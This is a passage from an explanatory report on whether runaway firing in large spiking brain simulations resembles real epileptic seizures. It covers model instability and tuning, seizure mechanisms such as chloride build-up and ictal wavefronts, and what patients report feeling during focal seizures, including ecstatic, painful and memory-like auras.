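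The human firing data came from 13 adults whom doctors were evaluating for epilepsy surgery. Researchers can rarely place electrodes inside a healthy person's brain, so modellers who want to match normal human firing often have to use data from people with epilepsy. Pronold and colleagues used only the two seconds before each stimulus in a task. Those recordings may contain no seizure activity, but they don't come from healthy brains.

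Pronold and colleagues also tested how far the effects of one spike would spread. They ran the model twice with identical settings and random numbers, but forced one neuron in primary visual cortex to fire an extra spike in the second run. Within 50 milliseconds, the pattern of spikes had changed in every area. The average delay was 29 milliseconds in the basic version and 25 in the best-fitting one. The extra spike changed when other neurons fired, but the result doesn't imply that it set off runaway excitation.

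### Mouse, fly and human-scale simulations

*Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a model of the mouse's visual cortex that was tuned to avoid seizure-like activity. The modellers set the strengths of the synapses by hand, scaling all connections of a given type together. They used just two training stimuli of half a second each, a moving grating and a grey screen. They tried to reproduce the neurons' average firing at rest and their response to the grating "while avoiding synchronous epileptic-like activity". They then kept the strengths fixed for every other stimulus. This shows that the modellers thought such activity likely enough to guard against, but not how often it occurred.

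*Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model* (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018) extended modelling of this area to all its layers, with about 230,000 neurons. About 51,000 of them are biophysically detailed, unlike the simple neurons in the Jülich models. Henry Markram and colleagues' 2015 cortical model, part of the Blue Brain Project, also uses detailed neurons, each with several compartments that have their own voltages. Results from simple neurons may not hold in these models, but Schuecker and colleagues expect that two stable states would also occur with somewhat more realistic neurons, where incoming spikes change how easily current crosses the membrane. In such neurons, a balanced increase in excitation and inhibition can make the network more stable, but an increase in excitation alone still makes the neurons fire faster.

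Models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce the known dynamics of some of its circuits, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A network stuck near saturation could hardly do this, so these models must be stable at some settings. We can't infer from this how much a modeller could change the synaptic strengths or the input before the activity grew out of control.

We can learn even less about stability from the largest simulations. Pronold and colleagues describe two earlier human brain models. One had a million neurons in most runs and 100 billion in one variant. The other had up to 86 billion, about as many as a human brain. The first could sustain its own activity, though that doesn't necessarily mean runaway firing. Both models had far fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain. This probably changes how activity behaves, so the stability or instability of such a model would not be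 good evidence about a model with a realistic number of synapses.

*Communication Sparsity in Distributed Spiking Neural Network Simulations to Improve Scalability* shows how much adjustment a smaller copy may need. The researchers built the macaque model at 16% of its original size to test how efficiently computers could exchange spikes. To get an average of 20 to 23 spikes per second, they made inhibitory synapses 15 times as strong as excitatory ones, instead of the usual 4 times. Newer hardware speeds up this work, but the strength of the synapses between areas still determines which state the macaque model enters when it runs on graphics processors in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025).

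### Why a wiring map is not enough

Tuning matters partly because brain scans don't supply every number in the model. The most detailed maps come from electron microscopy, which shows where neurons make contact but reveals little about their molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that these molecules determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. They include the receptors that respond to chemical signals and the channels that let current through the membrane. Two synapses could therefore look much alike in a scan but have quite different effects.

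Brain recordings can help modellers estimate unknown synaptic strengths, but they often can't determine all of them. Different combinations of strengths may produce similar activity, so a model can match the recordings even if its values are wrong. Researchers also seldom have both a wiring map and recordings from the same animal. According to Schuecker and colleagues, no available technique can measure precise synaptic strengths for whole populations of neurons.

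Even the number of synapses is uncertain in larger brains. *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier description of the macaque model, cites estimates for monkey visual cortex that range from 2,300 to 5,600 per neuron. The model uses the average, 3,950. The layers where connections start had been measured for only 24% of the connections between areas, and the modellers estimated the rest from the density of neurons. The human model takes this relationship between density and starting layer from the macaque. Anatomists have distinguished 69 types of neuron, but the human model has only two classes because nobody has measured the connections between all 69.

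Even if the wiring were correct, modelers would still have to determine the properties of the neurons. A Brazilian group led by Antonio Roque kept the connections of the local circuit model that served as the template for the macaque areas, but replaced its identical neurons with types that differed between populations. Plesser and colleagues report that this significantly affected the network's spontaneous activity.

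These uncertainties matter because modellers have to try different values, and some plausible values make a network unstable. If a modeller of Brunel's network knew only that inhibitory synapses were between 3 and 6 times as strong as excitatory ones, a third of that range would lie below the balance point of 4, where the network's activity excites further activity. The builders of the macaque model reached an unstable setting while correcting the opposite error.

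### How often it happens

Nobody can say what share of large brain simulations have become unstable, because papers usually describe the settings the modellers kept and seldom list the runs they abandoned. A stable published model might have worked on the first attempt or only after hundreds of failures.

Schmidt and colleagues provide an unusually informative list of simulations at eleven strengths of the connections between areas. The network became unstable at three of them (2, 2.1 and 2.5). This isn't a failure rate, because they concentrated their tests around the point where the behaviour changed, and the list doesn't include anything they tried before settling on the published design.

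The number of unreported runs is likely to grow as researchers automate the tuning. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes a model of mouse visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons, which a program trained in about six and a half hours on a single graphics processor. This kind of training repeatedly adjusts the connection strengths to bring the model's activity closer to recordings. If some intermediate settings produced runaway firing, a researcher who looked only at the finished model would not know.

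## How closely does simulated runaway activity resemble a real seizure?

Runaway firing in a model sounds much like the textbook account of a seizure, in which excitation escapes control and huge numbers of neurons fire together. Recordings from patients have complicated that account. In *Single-neuron dynamics in human focal epilepsy*, Truccolo, Donoghue and colleagues (2011) tracked the spikes of many individual neurons during seizures in people. While the seizures were starting and spreading, the neurons behaved very differently from one another and did not all fire in step. They behaved uniformly only at the end, when they stopped at nearly the same time and hardly any fired afterward.

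### What individual neurons do

Much of the evidence comes from people who may need epilepsy surgery. Surgeons place a grid of 96 tiny electrodes, 4 millimetres on a side, in the cortex near the suspected source of the seizures. Schevon, Weiss and colleagues (2012) used such grids in *Evidence of an inhibitory restraint of seizure activity in humans*. They found a sharp boundary between a core, where neurons fired intensely and in step, and a surrounding "ictal penumbra", where firing stayed low. The two regions can lie less than a millimetre apart, according to the review *Mapping Epileptic Activity*. The electrical waves in the penumbra were still large, so a doctor who looked only at those waves could not tell the penumbra from the core. The pattern resembles one in animals, where inhibition around a seizure holds it back.

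Truccolo and colleagues found varied firing while Schevon and colleagues found intense synchrony, perhaps partly because neurons in the core are hard to follow. Researchers tell neurons apart by the shapes of their spikes, and Merricks, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Single unit action potentials in humans and the effect of seizure activity*, isolated 305 probable neurons in four patients this way. In the core, the distinctive shapes disappeared during the seizure. Recordings from slices of mouse brain suggest that this happens because spikes shrink and broaden when neurons fire very intensely. A study that tracks individual neurons through a seizure will therefore tend to lose the ones in the core and keep the ones in the penumbra.

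Neurons can also synchronize without firing faster overall. *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* describes neurons that fired at many different frequencies before an absence seizure and at one shared frequency during it, which required some to slow down and others to speed up. A modeller who looked only for excessive firing rates could miss this kind of seizure.

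Inhibition can persist during a real seizure. In healthy cortex, excitatory and inhibitory activity rise and fall together, and Dehghani, Peyrache and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Balance of Excitation and Inhibition in Human and Monkey Neocortex*, confirmed this in waking and sleep. This balance broke down in all six seizures they examined, from two patients. In the seizure they describe most fully, inhibitory neurons dominated at first, and cells of both kinds variously fired faster, fired more slowly or stopped firing. The balance returned at different speeds, in some cases not until minutes after the seizure had ended on the EEG.

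Depannemaecker, Carlu and colleagues (2022), in *A Model for the Propagation of Seizure Activity in Normal Brain Tissue*, show three of these seizures in 24 probable inhibitory neurons and 68 probable excitatory ones. The inhibitory neurons fired at a high, steady rate while the excitatory neurons nearly stopped firing. The researchers interpret this as the tissue keeping an arriving seizure under control. A conference paper, *Inhibitory single neuron control of seizures and epileptic traveling waves in humans* (2014), also reports that inhibitory firing first increased as a seizure spread, and that this increase impeded the seizure. Dehghani and colleagues caution that early inhibition may not be typical of all focal seizures, and that they cannot tell from their data whether the loss of balance caused the seizures or resulted from them.

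### The slow processes behind a seizure

A spike lasts about a millisecond, but a seizure can last a minute or more. How a seizure unfolds over that time depends on slow changes inside and around the neurons, and the simplest spiking networks leave out most of these changes.

One of these changes is a build-up of chloride. Most inhibitory synapses in the cortex work by opening channels that let chloride through the membrane. This pulls the neuron's voltage towards the level at which chloride stops flowing, called the reversal potential. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Role of chloride concentration in modulating seizure transitions*, calculate it in millivolts as

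$$E_{Cl} = -26.7\,\ln\frac{[Cl]_{out}}{[Cl]_{in}}$$

where the brackets stand for the concentrations outside and inside the cell. With their normal values of 110 outside and 6 inside (in millimoles per litre), the reversal potential is -78 mV. Their model neurons rest at -58 mV, so opening the channels pulls the voltage down, away from the threshold.

Heavy use of these synapses lets chloride in faster than the neuron can pump it out. By the same formula, once the concentration inside reaches about 12.5, the reversal potential equals the resting voltage and inhibition can no longer lower a resting neuron's voltage. In one simulation the concentration peaked at 22. Gong and colleagues put the reversal potential at that concentration at -41 mV, above the neurons' baseline threshold of -45 mV, so "inhibitory" synapses would push a resting neuron towards firing. In Brunel's network, by contrast,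 an inhibitory spike has the same effect after an hour of constant use as at the start.

Potassium can both promote and limit intense firing. Firing neurons release it into the narrow spaces around them, where it builds up and makes nearby neurons easier to excite. *A model for focal seizure onset, propagation, evolution, and progression* (Liou, Smith and colleagues, 2020) mentions this build-up as a proposed cause of seizure onset. But intense firing opens slow potassium channels in a neuron's own membrane, and the current through them makes it harder for that neuron to keep firing over the next few seconds.

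Depolarization block can also help or hinder a seizure. In this state, strong excitation keeps a neuron's sodium channels from resetting, so it cannot spike. If inhibitory neurons enter this state first, they stop inhibiting the excitatory neurons around them, and the seizure can spread. If excitatory neurons enter it, they stop exciting other neurons, which can hinder the seizure.

Seizures often end abruptly. Proix, Jirsa and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the spatiotemporal diversity of seizure propagation and termination*, note that many focal seizures stop in all the affected areas together, though some break up into clusters that stop at different times. Truccolo and colleagues recorded silence afterwards, but Merricks and colleagues found that individual neurons soon resumed firing. They infer from this quick recovery that the lasting impairment after a seizure comes from a disturbance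 of the network rather than from worn-out neurons.

### A simulated seizure from start to finish

Liou and colleagues wanted to know how few of these processes a model needs to produce a realistic focal seizure. They included chloride build-up, the slow potassium current, and a faster form of adaptation that raises a neuron's threshold after it fires. Potassium outside the cells stays constant in their model, and inhibitory neurons have no voltages of their own.

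The simplest version is a line of 500 small populations of neurons, each of which can fire at up to 200 spikes per second. Each population excites its near neighbours and inhibits those slightly farther away. One sixth of the inhibition spreads evenly over the entire network. The network never has a seizure on its own, so the modellers start one by briefly injecting current into a small patch.

If the current is strong enough, the patch keeps firing after the current ends. This steady, rapid firing is the tonic stage. The patch also strongly inhibits the neurons just outside it, which keeps them quiet at first but loads them with chloride. After a while the inhibition fails and these neurons start to fire too, inhibiting the neurons beyond them. The edge of the seizure, or ictal wavefront, advances in this way. Liou and colleagues report that it moves at about 0.8 millimetres per second in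 patients.

In the simulation, a slow potassium current builds up behind the wavefront until the neurons can no longer fire continuously and instead fire in bursts separated by silences. The seizure then passes from its tonic to its clonic stage. Each burst starts near the wavefront and travels back towards the middle of the seizure, about 170 times as fast as the wavefront moves outward. In patients, bursts travel at around 26 centimetres per second, roughly 300 times as fast as the wavefront. At that speed they can look simultaneous over a large part of the brain, which may be one reason seizures seem more synchronous on an EEG than they are.

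The seizure's growth helps end it. As more of the network joins in, inhibition across the whole network gets stronger and the wavefront slows. Once it moves too slowly to stay ahead of the potassium current, it disappears. The bursts then become weaker and less frequent. The longer silences between them give neurons time to pump out chloride, so inhibition recovers, and after one last burst the activity stops. *The ictal wavefront is the spatiotemporal source of discharges* describes a similar ending in one patient, whose discharges came at regular intervals until 36 seconds after onset, then became irregular and abruptly stopped.

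Liou and colleagues changed one value at a time to see what each process contributes. In the standard model, excess chloride clears with a time constant of 5 seconds. Seizures could not sustain themselves when it was 3 seconds or less, and they spread to the edge of the network when it was 6 seconds or more. A strong enough slow potassium current also prevented seizures. At the weak end of the current's range, the network never left the tonic stage, which is the closest this model comes to a network stuck in a high-activity state.

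When the modellers replaced chloride with an abstract variable that weakened inhibition during a few seconds of heavy use, all the stages still appeared. An emulation that did not track chloride could therefore still have a realistic seizure if something else in it weakened inhibition in the same way.

Liou and colleagues simulated the same seizure ten times on a two-dimensional grid of 50 by 50 populations, with random background noise. In three runs, the bursts curled into spiral waves that kept re-exciting the same tissue indefinitely. They compare this to status epilepticus, a medical emergency in which a seizure does not end by itself. A single strong 30-millisecond pulse to the whole network stopped the spirals, but a pulse half as strong did not.

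One seizure could also make the next more likely. In a version with 2,000 spiking neurons, the modellers let each seizure strengthen or weaken connections by up to a third, depending on the order in which neurons fired. Background input that was harmless before the first seizure could then set off another. An emulation that learns might acquire epilepsy in this way, though a model with fixed connections cannot.

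The match with patients is impressive for such a simple model, but Liou and colleagues checked it against only four seizures in two people. They left out five other patients, who had generalized seizures or whose electrodes had not picked up a core or wavefront. The model shows that a few known processes are enough to produce this kind of seizure, though it is still uncertain how many human seizures work this way.

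### Other models of seizures

Gong and colleagues used the same framework with a grid of 100 by 100 neurons. Real inhibitory channels also let some bicarbonate through, so the researchers varied how much of the inhibitory current chloride carries. When chloride carried all of it, the network had a tonic stage and then a clonic stage. At 94%, spiral waves kept the seizure going indefinitely, but seizures at 97% and 90% ended by themselves. At 89%, the tonic stage disappeared and the network went straight into bursts. At 60%, the same stimulus failed to start a seizure. The risk of endless activity therefore does not simply rise with chloride's share of the current, and a modeller who tested only the two ends of the range could miss it.

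A leaky integrate-and-fire network can also produce a seizure-like spread if its synapses weaken with use. In *Mechanisms of Seizure Propagation in 2-Dimensional Centre-Surround Recurrent Networks*, Hall and Kuhlmann (2013) simulated 2,500 excitatory and 625 inhibitory neurons in a patch of cortex 2 millimetres wide, aiming to match two experiments on brain slices. In one, a drug blocks inhibition, and activity spreads at up to 100 millimetres per second. In the other, the fluid around the slice contains too little magnesium, which strengthens excitation, and activity spreads at 0.1 to 10 millimetres per second.

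Weakening inhibition everywhere was enough to produce the fast spread. The slow spread required inhibitory synapses to weaken with use, so that inhibition in each new area contained the activity for a while before failing. Activity moving at 100 millimetres per second would cross 5 centimetres of cortex in half a second, whereas the wavefront in patients would take about a minute. The runaway activity in the macaque model settled into its high state within about a tenth of a second, so it resembles the activity in the slice with blocked inhibition much more than it resembles a spreading focal seizure.

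Depannemaecker and colleagues gave a simulated network of 10,000 neurons a surge of input, as if a seizure had arrived from elsewhere. In two of their three types of network, chance differences in the input determined whether the inhibitory neurons contained the surge or the excitatory neurons joined in and amplified it. When the excitatory neurons amplified it, they reached about 200 spikes per second, the maximum that their 5-millisecond recovery time allows. They did so even though they become harder to excite as they fire, so a little of this fatigue does not always keep a network below its maximum rate.

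In zebrafish larvae, microscopes can follow single neurons throughout the whole brain. Liu and Baraban (2019) used a drug to cause seizures that involved every major brain region and spread from front to back, as described in *Network Properties Revealed during Multi-Scale Calcium Imaging of Seizure Activity in Zebrafish*. Burrows (2022) fitted a spiking network to similar recordings in his thesis, *Whole Brain Network Dynamics of Epileptic Seizures at Single Cell Resolution*. To reproduce generalized seizures, the model mainly needed denser connections. A fish can't grow that many connections in a few minutes, so the extra ones presumably represent existing connections that have become more effective.

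Burrows also tested how well the simulated zebrafish network separated different inputs and how wide a range of inputs it could respond to, and found that the denser connections disrupted its responses. *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale* (Burrows, Diana and colleagues, 2023) describes the seizing brain as both chaotic, meaning that small differences in activity grow over time, and inflexible, meaning that the brain moves through a narrower set of patterns than usual.

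### A network stuck at its ceiling

A network like Brunel's, stuck near its ceiling of 500 spikes per second, has no slow processes to change its firing. Its inhibition doesn't weaken or recover, and no slow current breaks the firing into bursts, so nothing moves the network from one stage to another.

Such a network can represent very little. With the values Brunel used, doubling a neuron's steady input from 25 to 50 mV roughly triples its firing rate, from 42 to 129 spikes per second. But doubling the input from 1,000 to 2,000 mV raises the rate by only about 5%, from 454 to 476, a difference other neurons could barely detect. The rates are inflexible, as in the zebrafish, but hardly chaotic, since they return to the same ceiling after a small disturbance.

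Human seizures also reduce the variety of activity, though less completely. In *Focal seizures induce spatiotemporally organized spiking activity in the human cortex*, Diamond, Chapeton and colleagues (2024) recorded from five men and found that neurons fired in very similar sequences from one burst to the next. If the order of spikes normally carries information, a repeating sequence carries less of it. But the sequence is still a pattern in time, and neurons outside the seizure's core may be doing something else.

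| | Focal seizure in a person | Model of Liou and colleagues | Simple network near saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firing rate** | High in the core, low in the penumbra | Steady and high at first, then bursts and silences | Close to 500 spikes per second throughout |
| **Synchrony** | Varies by place and stage | Coordinated bursts after the tonic stage | Regular firing, often largely in step |
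| **Spread** | Slow wavefront, fast bursts behind it | Slow wavefront, fast bursts behind it | Most of the network in a fraction of a second |
| **Ending** | Usually by itself, then near-silence | Usually by itself, but 3 of 10 noisy runs never ended | Possibly never, unless someone intervenes |
| **Capacity to represent different inputs** | Reduced, by an unknown amount | Not tested | Almost none |

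### Which simulated failures are seizures?

The model of Liou and colleagues has seizures in a fairly full sense. Its activity spreads because inhibition fails, changes character as the neurons tire, and usually ends because of processes within the network. The runs that never ended count too, since status epilepticus is a real condition and the spiral waves have counterparts in animals. By the same standard, an emulation that included these slow processes could have a real seizure, even if a wrongly set connection strength caused it.

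When a simple simulated network runs away because its inhibition is too weak, its activity partly resembles a real seizure. The first fraction of a second looks like activity in a slice of brain after a drug has blocked inhibition, and the cause is much the same, so "seizure-like" is a fair description of that surge. The resemblance ends at the point where living neurons would begin to tire, because the simulated ones do not.

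Permanent firing near saturation differs from a real seizure. Living neurons may fire extremely fast briefly, but depolarization block or slow currents interrupt them. No recording described here shows a brain in which most neurons fire at their maximum rate indefinitely, and it is hard to see how a living brain could do this. *Disinhibition-induced transitions between absence and tonic-clonic epileptic seizures* lists "saturated firing" as a separate state from the tonic and clonic oscillations in its model.

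An early emulation might be more likely to saturate than to have a true seizure. Chloride build-up and depolarization block matter much less in ordinary activity than in seizures, so a model could match recordings from a healthy brain quite well without them. Its builders might discover the omission only when the simulated activity ran away. Patients' reports would then be a reasonable guide to the first moments of the runaway but a poor guide to what followed, because no patient has ever been in a saturated state.

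## What do people feel during a focal seizure?

An aura is the part of a focal seizure that a person can describe. It usually lasts from a few seconds to about half a minute (Picard, 2023, *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*). What a person feels depends on which group of neurons the seizure involves, so auras vary greatly between people but tend to be alike for the same person.

### The common auras

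In *The Localizing and Lateralizing Value of Auras in Lesional Partial Epilepsy Patients*, Ye, Cho and colleagues (2012) studied the records of 276 outpatients at a hospital in Seoul. Each patient's brain scan showed damage in only one lobe, where the researchers assumed the seizures began. About 64% of the patients had experienced at least one of 13 kinds of aura.

Auras were especially common in patients with damage to the inner part of a temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. 76% of these patients had auras, compared with 34% of those with frontal lobe damage. The inner temporal lobe contains the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the amygdala, which is important for emotion.

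| Aura | Patients (of 276) | Where the damage was |
|---|---|---|
| Nausea or a rising sensation in the stomach | 44 | Inner temporal lobe (25% of those patients, 7% of the rest) |
| Emotion | 35 | No clear pattern |
| Altered memory or thought, such as déjà vu or a dreamlike state | 32 | Inner temporal lobe (18%, against 6%) |
| Palpitations, breathlessness, gooseflesh and similar | 23 | Inner temporal lobe (14%, against 3%) |
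| Flashes, distorted vision or whole scenes | 18 | Parietal lobe (4 of 17 patients) and occipital lobe (2 of 5) |
| Spinning | 10 | No clear pattern |
| Tingling, pain or electric sensations on one side | 9 | Parietal lobe (3 of 17) |
| Similar sensations throughout the body | 6 | Parietal lobe (2 of 17) |
| Smells | 6 | Temporal lobe only |
| Sounds | 4 | Temporal lobe in 3 of the 4 |

The other categories were headache or light-headedness (23 patients), difficulty with language (15), and a mixed group (46) that included feelings patients could not put into words.

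Many of these sensations match what the tissue involved normally does. The occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, processes vision, and the parietal lobe in front of it helps process touch. Fornari Caprara, Ali and colleagues (2023) explain in *Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy* that tingling can also move across the body in an order that follows the body's map in the cortex, where neighbouring patches of skin mostly have neighbouring patches of neurons. At the 0.8 millimetres per second that Liou and colleagues give for the ictal wavefront, a seizure would take about 12 seconds to cross one centimetre of this map.

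Most auras involving sound are simple too. *Lateralizing value of the auditory aura in partial seizures* (2006) describes 121 people, from a series of 8,000 patients with epilepsy, whose seizures began with a change in hearing. Simple hallucinations were the main symptom in 67 of them and complex ones in 22. The other 32 had illusions, in which real sounds seemed different.

Some of the auras that Ye and colleagues classed as "psychic" are much stranger. Patients felt that they were being absorbed into something, or that they knew another person's thoughts.

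### Why the percentages differ so much

Estimates of how many people have auras depend on whom researchers ask and how they ask. Ye and colleagues compare their figure of 64% with the 81% found in an earlier study of 179 patients who had surgery or prolonged EEG monitoring. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, summarizes a survey of 1,897 people in Denmark, Norway and the United States. Only 31% reported auras in a structured interview, but the survey also included people with generalized epilepsy.

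The share of people who report auras can double depending on how researchers ask. *Auras in generalized epilepsy* describes 537 people with tonic-clonic seizures, of whom 34% reported auras in their own words. When researchers asked about a list of possible symptoms, the figure rose to 72%. Part of the increase may have occurred because the list included outward signs, such as a turning head.

Reported rates of déjà vu, the feeling of having already lived through the present moment, show a similar spread. *Non-ictal, interictal and ictal déjà vu*, a meta-analysis, combined 11 studies and estimated that 22% of people with epilepsy have it during seizures (margin of error 15% to 32%). Ye and colleagues found it in only 6 of 276 patients. The rates in the 11 studies also differed greatly, so the average is a poor guide to the rate in any particular group of patients.

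### How can a crude discharge produce an organized experience?

A seizure can make somebody hear familiar music or relive a scene, which is harder to explain than the flashes caused by abnormal firing in visual cortex. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described such "dreamy states" in the nineteenth century and linked them to seizures that start in the inner temporal lobe.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield found that he could sometimes cause these experiences. While operating on awake patients with epilepsy, he touched the exposed cortex with an electrode and asked what they felt. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, reports that a few patients relived a moment from their past, with its sights and sounds. The experience stopped as soon as he turned off the current and returned when he turned it on again. *The Brain's Record of Auditory and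 Visual Experience* (Penfield, 1963) gives examples that include spoken words, voices, music and fragments of experience that patients could not always place.

Penfield took these reports as evidence that the brain keeps a detailed record of past experience. Gloor (1990), in *Experiential phenomena of temporal lobe epilepsy*, offered an explanation that does not need such a record. He argued that these experiences come from activity in the temporal lobe rather than from the seizure paralysing it. On his account, a memory or perception is a pattern of excitation and inhibition across a widespread network. The network can recreate the whole pattern from an active fragment, even with a good deal of random noise.

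A toy network, not taken from Gloor, shows how this could work. Suppose that a certain experience corresponds to a pattern across 100 neurons, with 50 active (+1) and 50 inactive (-1). Let $s_i$ be neuron $i$'s state in the pattern. The connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ has strength $s_i s_j$, so it is positive if their states match and negative if they differ. If $a_j$ is the current state of neuron $j$, the input to neuron $i$ is

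$$h_i = \sum_j s_i s_j a_j = s_i\,(n_{right} - n_{wrong})$$

where $n_{right}$ and $n_{wrong}$ are the numbers of neurons currently in the right and wrong states for the pattern.

If a discharge happens to put 20 neurons into the right state while the other 80 are at a neutral value of 0, every neuron receives an input of 20 toward its right state, and the full pattern appears. If noise also puts 10 of the neutral neurons into the wrong state, the input falls to 10, still in the right direction. With 20 neurons in the wrong state, the input falls to zero and the network recalls nothing.

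Gloor also expected a limit of this kind, because noise increases as a seizure develops. The toy network passes this limit well before it saturates. If all 100 neurons are active, 50 match the pattern and 50 don't, so the pattern gets no support. An emulation might therefore have an organized, dreamlike experience early in a runaway and lose it as more neurons joined. Real networks store many overlapping patterns, so the change would probably be less tidy.

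### Memories from an electrode

Surgeons today often place thin electrodes deep in the brain for days at a time to find where seizures start. Stimulating the tissue through these electrodes has helped with an old disagreement about whether dreamy states come from the outer surface of the temporal lobe, where Penfield produced them, or from deeper structures. In *Anatomical origin of déjà vu and vivid 'memories'*, Bancaud, Brunet-Bourgin and colleagues (1994) recount that other researchers had since evoked dreamy states from two of these deeper structures, the hippocampus and amygdala. Gloor suspected that surface stimulation produced them only when it set off an after-discharge, which is firing that outlasts the current, and this spread inward.

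The kind of experience depends on the site even within this small area. *Cognitive and Emotional Mapping With SEEG*, a review of work with deep electrodes, reports that stimulating the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, produced déjà vu much more often than stimulating the surrounding structures. Stimulating the neighbouring perirhinal cortex brought back memories of scenes. *The Brain's High School Spot* (Neuroskeptic, 2011) describes a man in his thirties in whom stimulating a single spot in the left temporal lobe brought back memories of high school.

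Most such memories are much less vivid than Penfield's famous cases. *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation* (2017) reviewed 80 years of reports and found that most of the memories had little detail. Only a few were of specific events, and these came only from stimulating the hippocampus. This does not fit well with the idea that the brain stores detailed recordings that an electrode can play back. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) discusses the possibility that some of these experiences are new mental events, created by the stimulation, that the patient mistakes for memories, perhaps partly because of how the surgeon asks about them.

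Stimulation also fails far more often than it succeeds. In 39 patients with Alzheimer's disease, surgeons tested electrodes near the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix* reports flashback-like episodes at 66 of the 2,054 stimulation settings tested, or about 3%.

The memory's accuracy would matter little for an emulation, because a false memory is still an experience. However, a network can only complete patterns it already contains, so the argument applies better to a faithful copy of a particular brain than to a generic model with random connections.

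### Ecstatic seizures

A few people feel bliss at the start of their seizures. Dostoevsky seems to have been one of them, and he gave similar seizures to Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot*. Picard, a neurologist in Geneva, describes patients who felt warmth rising through the body, a loss of the boundary between themselves and the world, and an "eternal now". One atheist physicist became a Christian after having such seizures.

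Detailed interviews suggested that patients felt certainty first, as if everything were suddenly clear and coherent, and that this certainty gave rise to the bliss. Before the interviews, Picard had thought that intense pleasure was the core of the experience.

Ecstatic seizures are rare, though probably underreported. A 2016 review found 52 cases in the medical literature, and Picard has identified about 30 patients herself. Some patients cannot find words for the experience or fear that doctors will think they are mentally ill. According to *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus*, some are also reluctant to take medication because they want to keep the pleasant sensations.

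Doctors long suspected the temporal lobe, where many of these patients have abnormal EEGs or tumours. In 2009, Picard and the neuroanatomist Bud Craig proposed the anterior insula instead. The insula, a region of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, helps the brain sense the state of the body.

The best evidence came in 2013 from a 23-year-old woman whose case Gschwind and Picard (2016) describe in *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*. Her seizures began in the right inner temporal lobe, but the bliss came when the discharge reached the upper front part of the insula, within a second of onset. When doctors stimulated that spot, she felt a "very pleasant funny sensation of floating and a sweet shiver", as in her usual auras. When they stimulated her right amygdala, she felt anxiety and pressure in her stomach.

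Doctors have since reproduced ecstatic auras by stimulating the same region in at least six patients. *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, by Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, reports the same effect in three more people, whose own seizures were not ecstatic. But in many other patients, stimulating this region causes no ecstasy.

Picard's preferred explanation is that the insula compares the body's signals with the brain's predictions and produces an error signal when they differ. If a seizure blocks the error signal, the body seems to match the predictions perfectly, and the person feels certain and at ease. The seizure would then cause the experience by interrupting a normal function, whereas Gloor thought that a seizure recreates experiences by activating a network. Both could be right about different auras. If Picard is right, the immediate effect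 of runaway firing could be to block a signal, and what an emulation felt would depend on what that signal normally does. Nobody has tested her explanation directly.

### Pain

Seizures can also cause pain. *Paroxysmal pain as the only presentation of focal epilepsy* (Garcez, Marques and colleagues, 2020) describes a 55-year-old man with a brain tumour who had sudden, excruciating pain in his right arm and the right side of his face. Nothing was wrong with his arm. An EEG showed abnormal rhythmic activity on the left side of his brain, and epilepsy drugs controlled the pain.

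Cases like his are rare, occurring in 0.2% to 2.8% of people with epilepsy according to Garcez and colleagues. *Reappraisal of epileptic pain as a rare symptom of seizures* found early, prominent pain in the records of only nine of 4,736 patients. Four felt it mainly in the limbs or elsewhere away from the head and trunk, three in the head, and two in the abdomen. *A rare but treatable cause of recurrent chest pain* cites estimates as high as 23.6%, and suggests that people from different cultures may perceive pain differently. Whether headaches are counted probably also affects the estimates. In *Headache as an aura in patients with focal and generalized seizures*, Kim and Kwack (2024) found that 103 of 1,321 patients with focal seizures (7.8%) had headache as an aura. That rate, for headache alone, is well above the usual range for pain.

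Pain on one side of the body during a focal seizure tends to come from the insula and the cortex that covers it. *Painful Todd's* describes a patient whose seizures began partly in the back of the insula, and stimulating the insula reproduced the pain. Seizures in different parts of the insula can therefore cause bliss or severe pain.

Convulsions may hurt if the person stays conscious. *Painful generalised clonic and tonic-clonic seizures with retained consciousness* (Bell, Walczak and colleagues, 1997) describes two people who remained conscious while both sides of their bodies convulsed, and both had prominent pain.

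### Is abnormal activity usually unpleasant?

Patients' reports give only limited support to the idea that violent, disordered firing feels bad. Of the 271 auras that Ye and colleagues counted, 33 were bad feelings such as anxiety, low mood or fear, and two were euphoria. The other 87% were not primarily emotional, but we can't conclude that they were all neutral, because they included nausea and breathlessness, and the researchers did not ask patients to rate how pleasant each aura was.

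When auras do involve emotion, it is usually negative. The ratio of 33 to 2 may be too extreme, because people are reluctant to mention ecstatic seizures, but unreported cases are unlikely to reverse it. The emotions also vary in intensity. *Ictal Affect*, an older psychiatric paper, calls those of most patients "meager and crude".

Electrode studies suggest that what a patient feels depends more on the location of a discharge than on its strength. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* shows a recording in which a weak current (1.6 milliamperes) applied to the insula for five seconds caused an ecstatic aura without any visible after-discharge. By contrast, a patient can have an entire seizure without noticing anything.

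These unnoticed events are called subclinical seizures. *Auras and subclinical seizures* (1990) followed 40 patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Twenty-three had subclinical seizures, and 11 had auras with a discharge that the electrodes detected. The discharges usually looked the same whether or not the patient felt anything. *Characteristics of subclinical seizures in an adult epilepsy population* (Lankhuijzen, Cloherty and colleagues, 2026) used only scalp electrodes and found subclinical seizures in 31 of 116 patients. Nearly half of those 31 had them every day.

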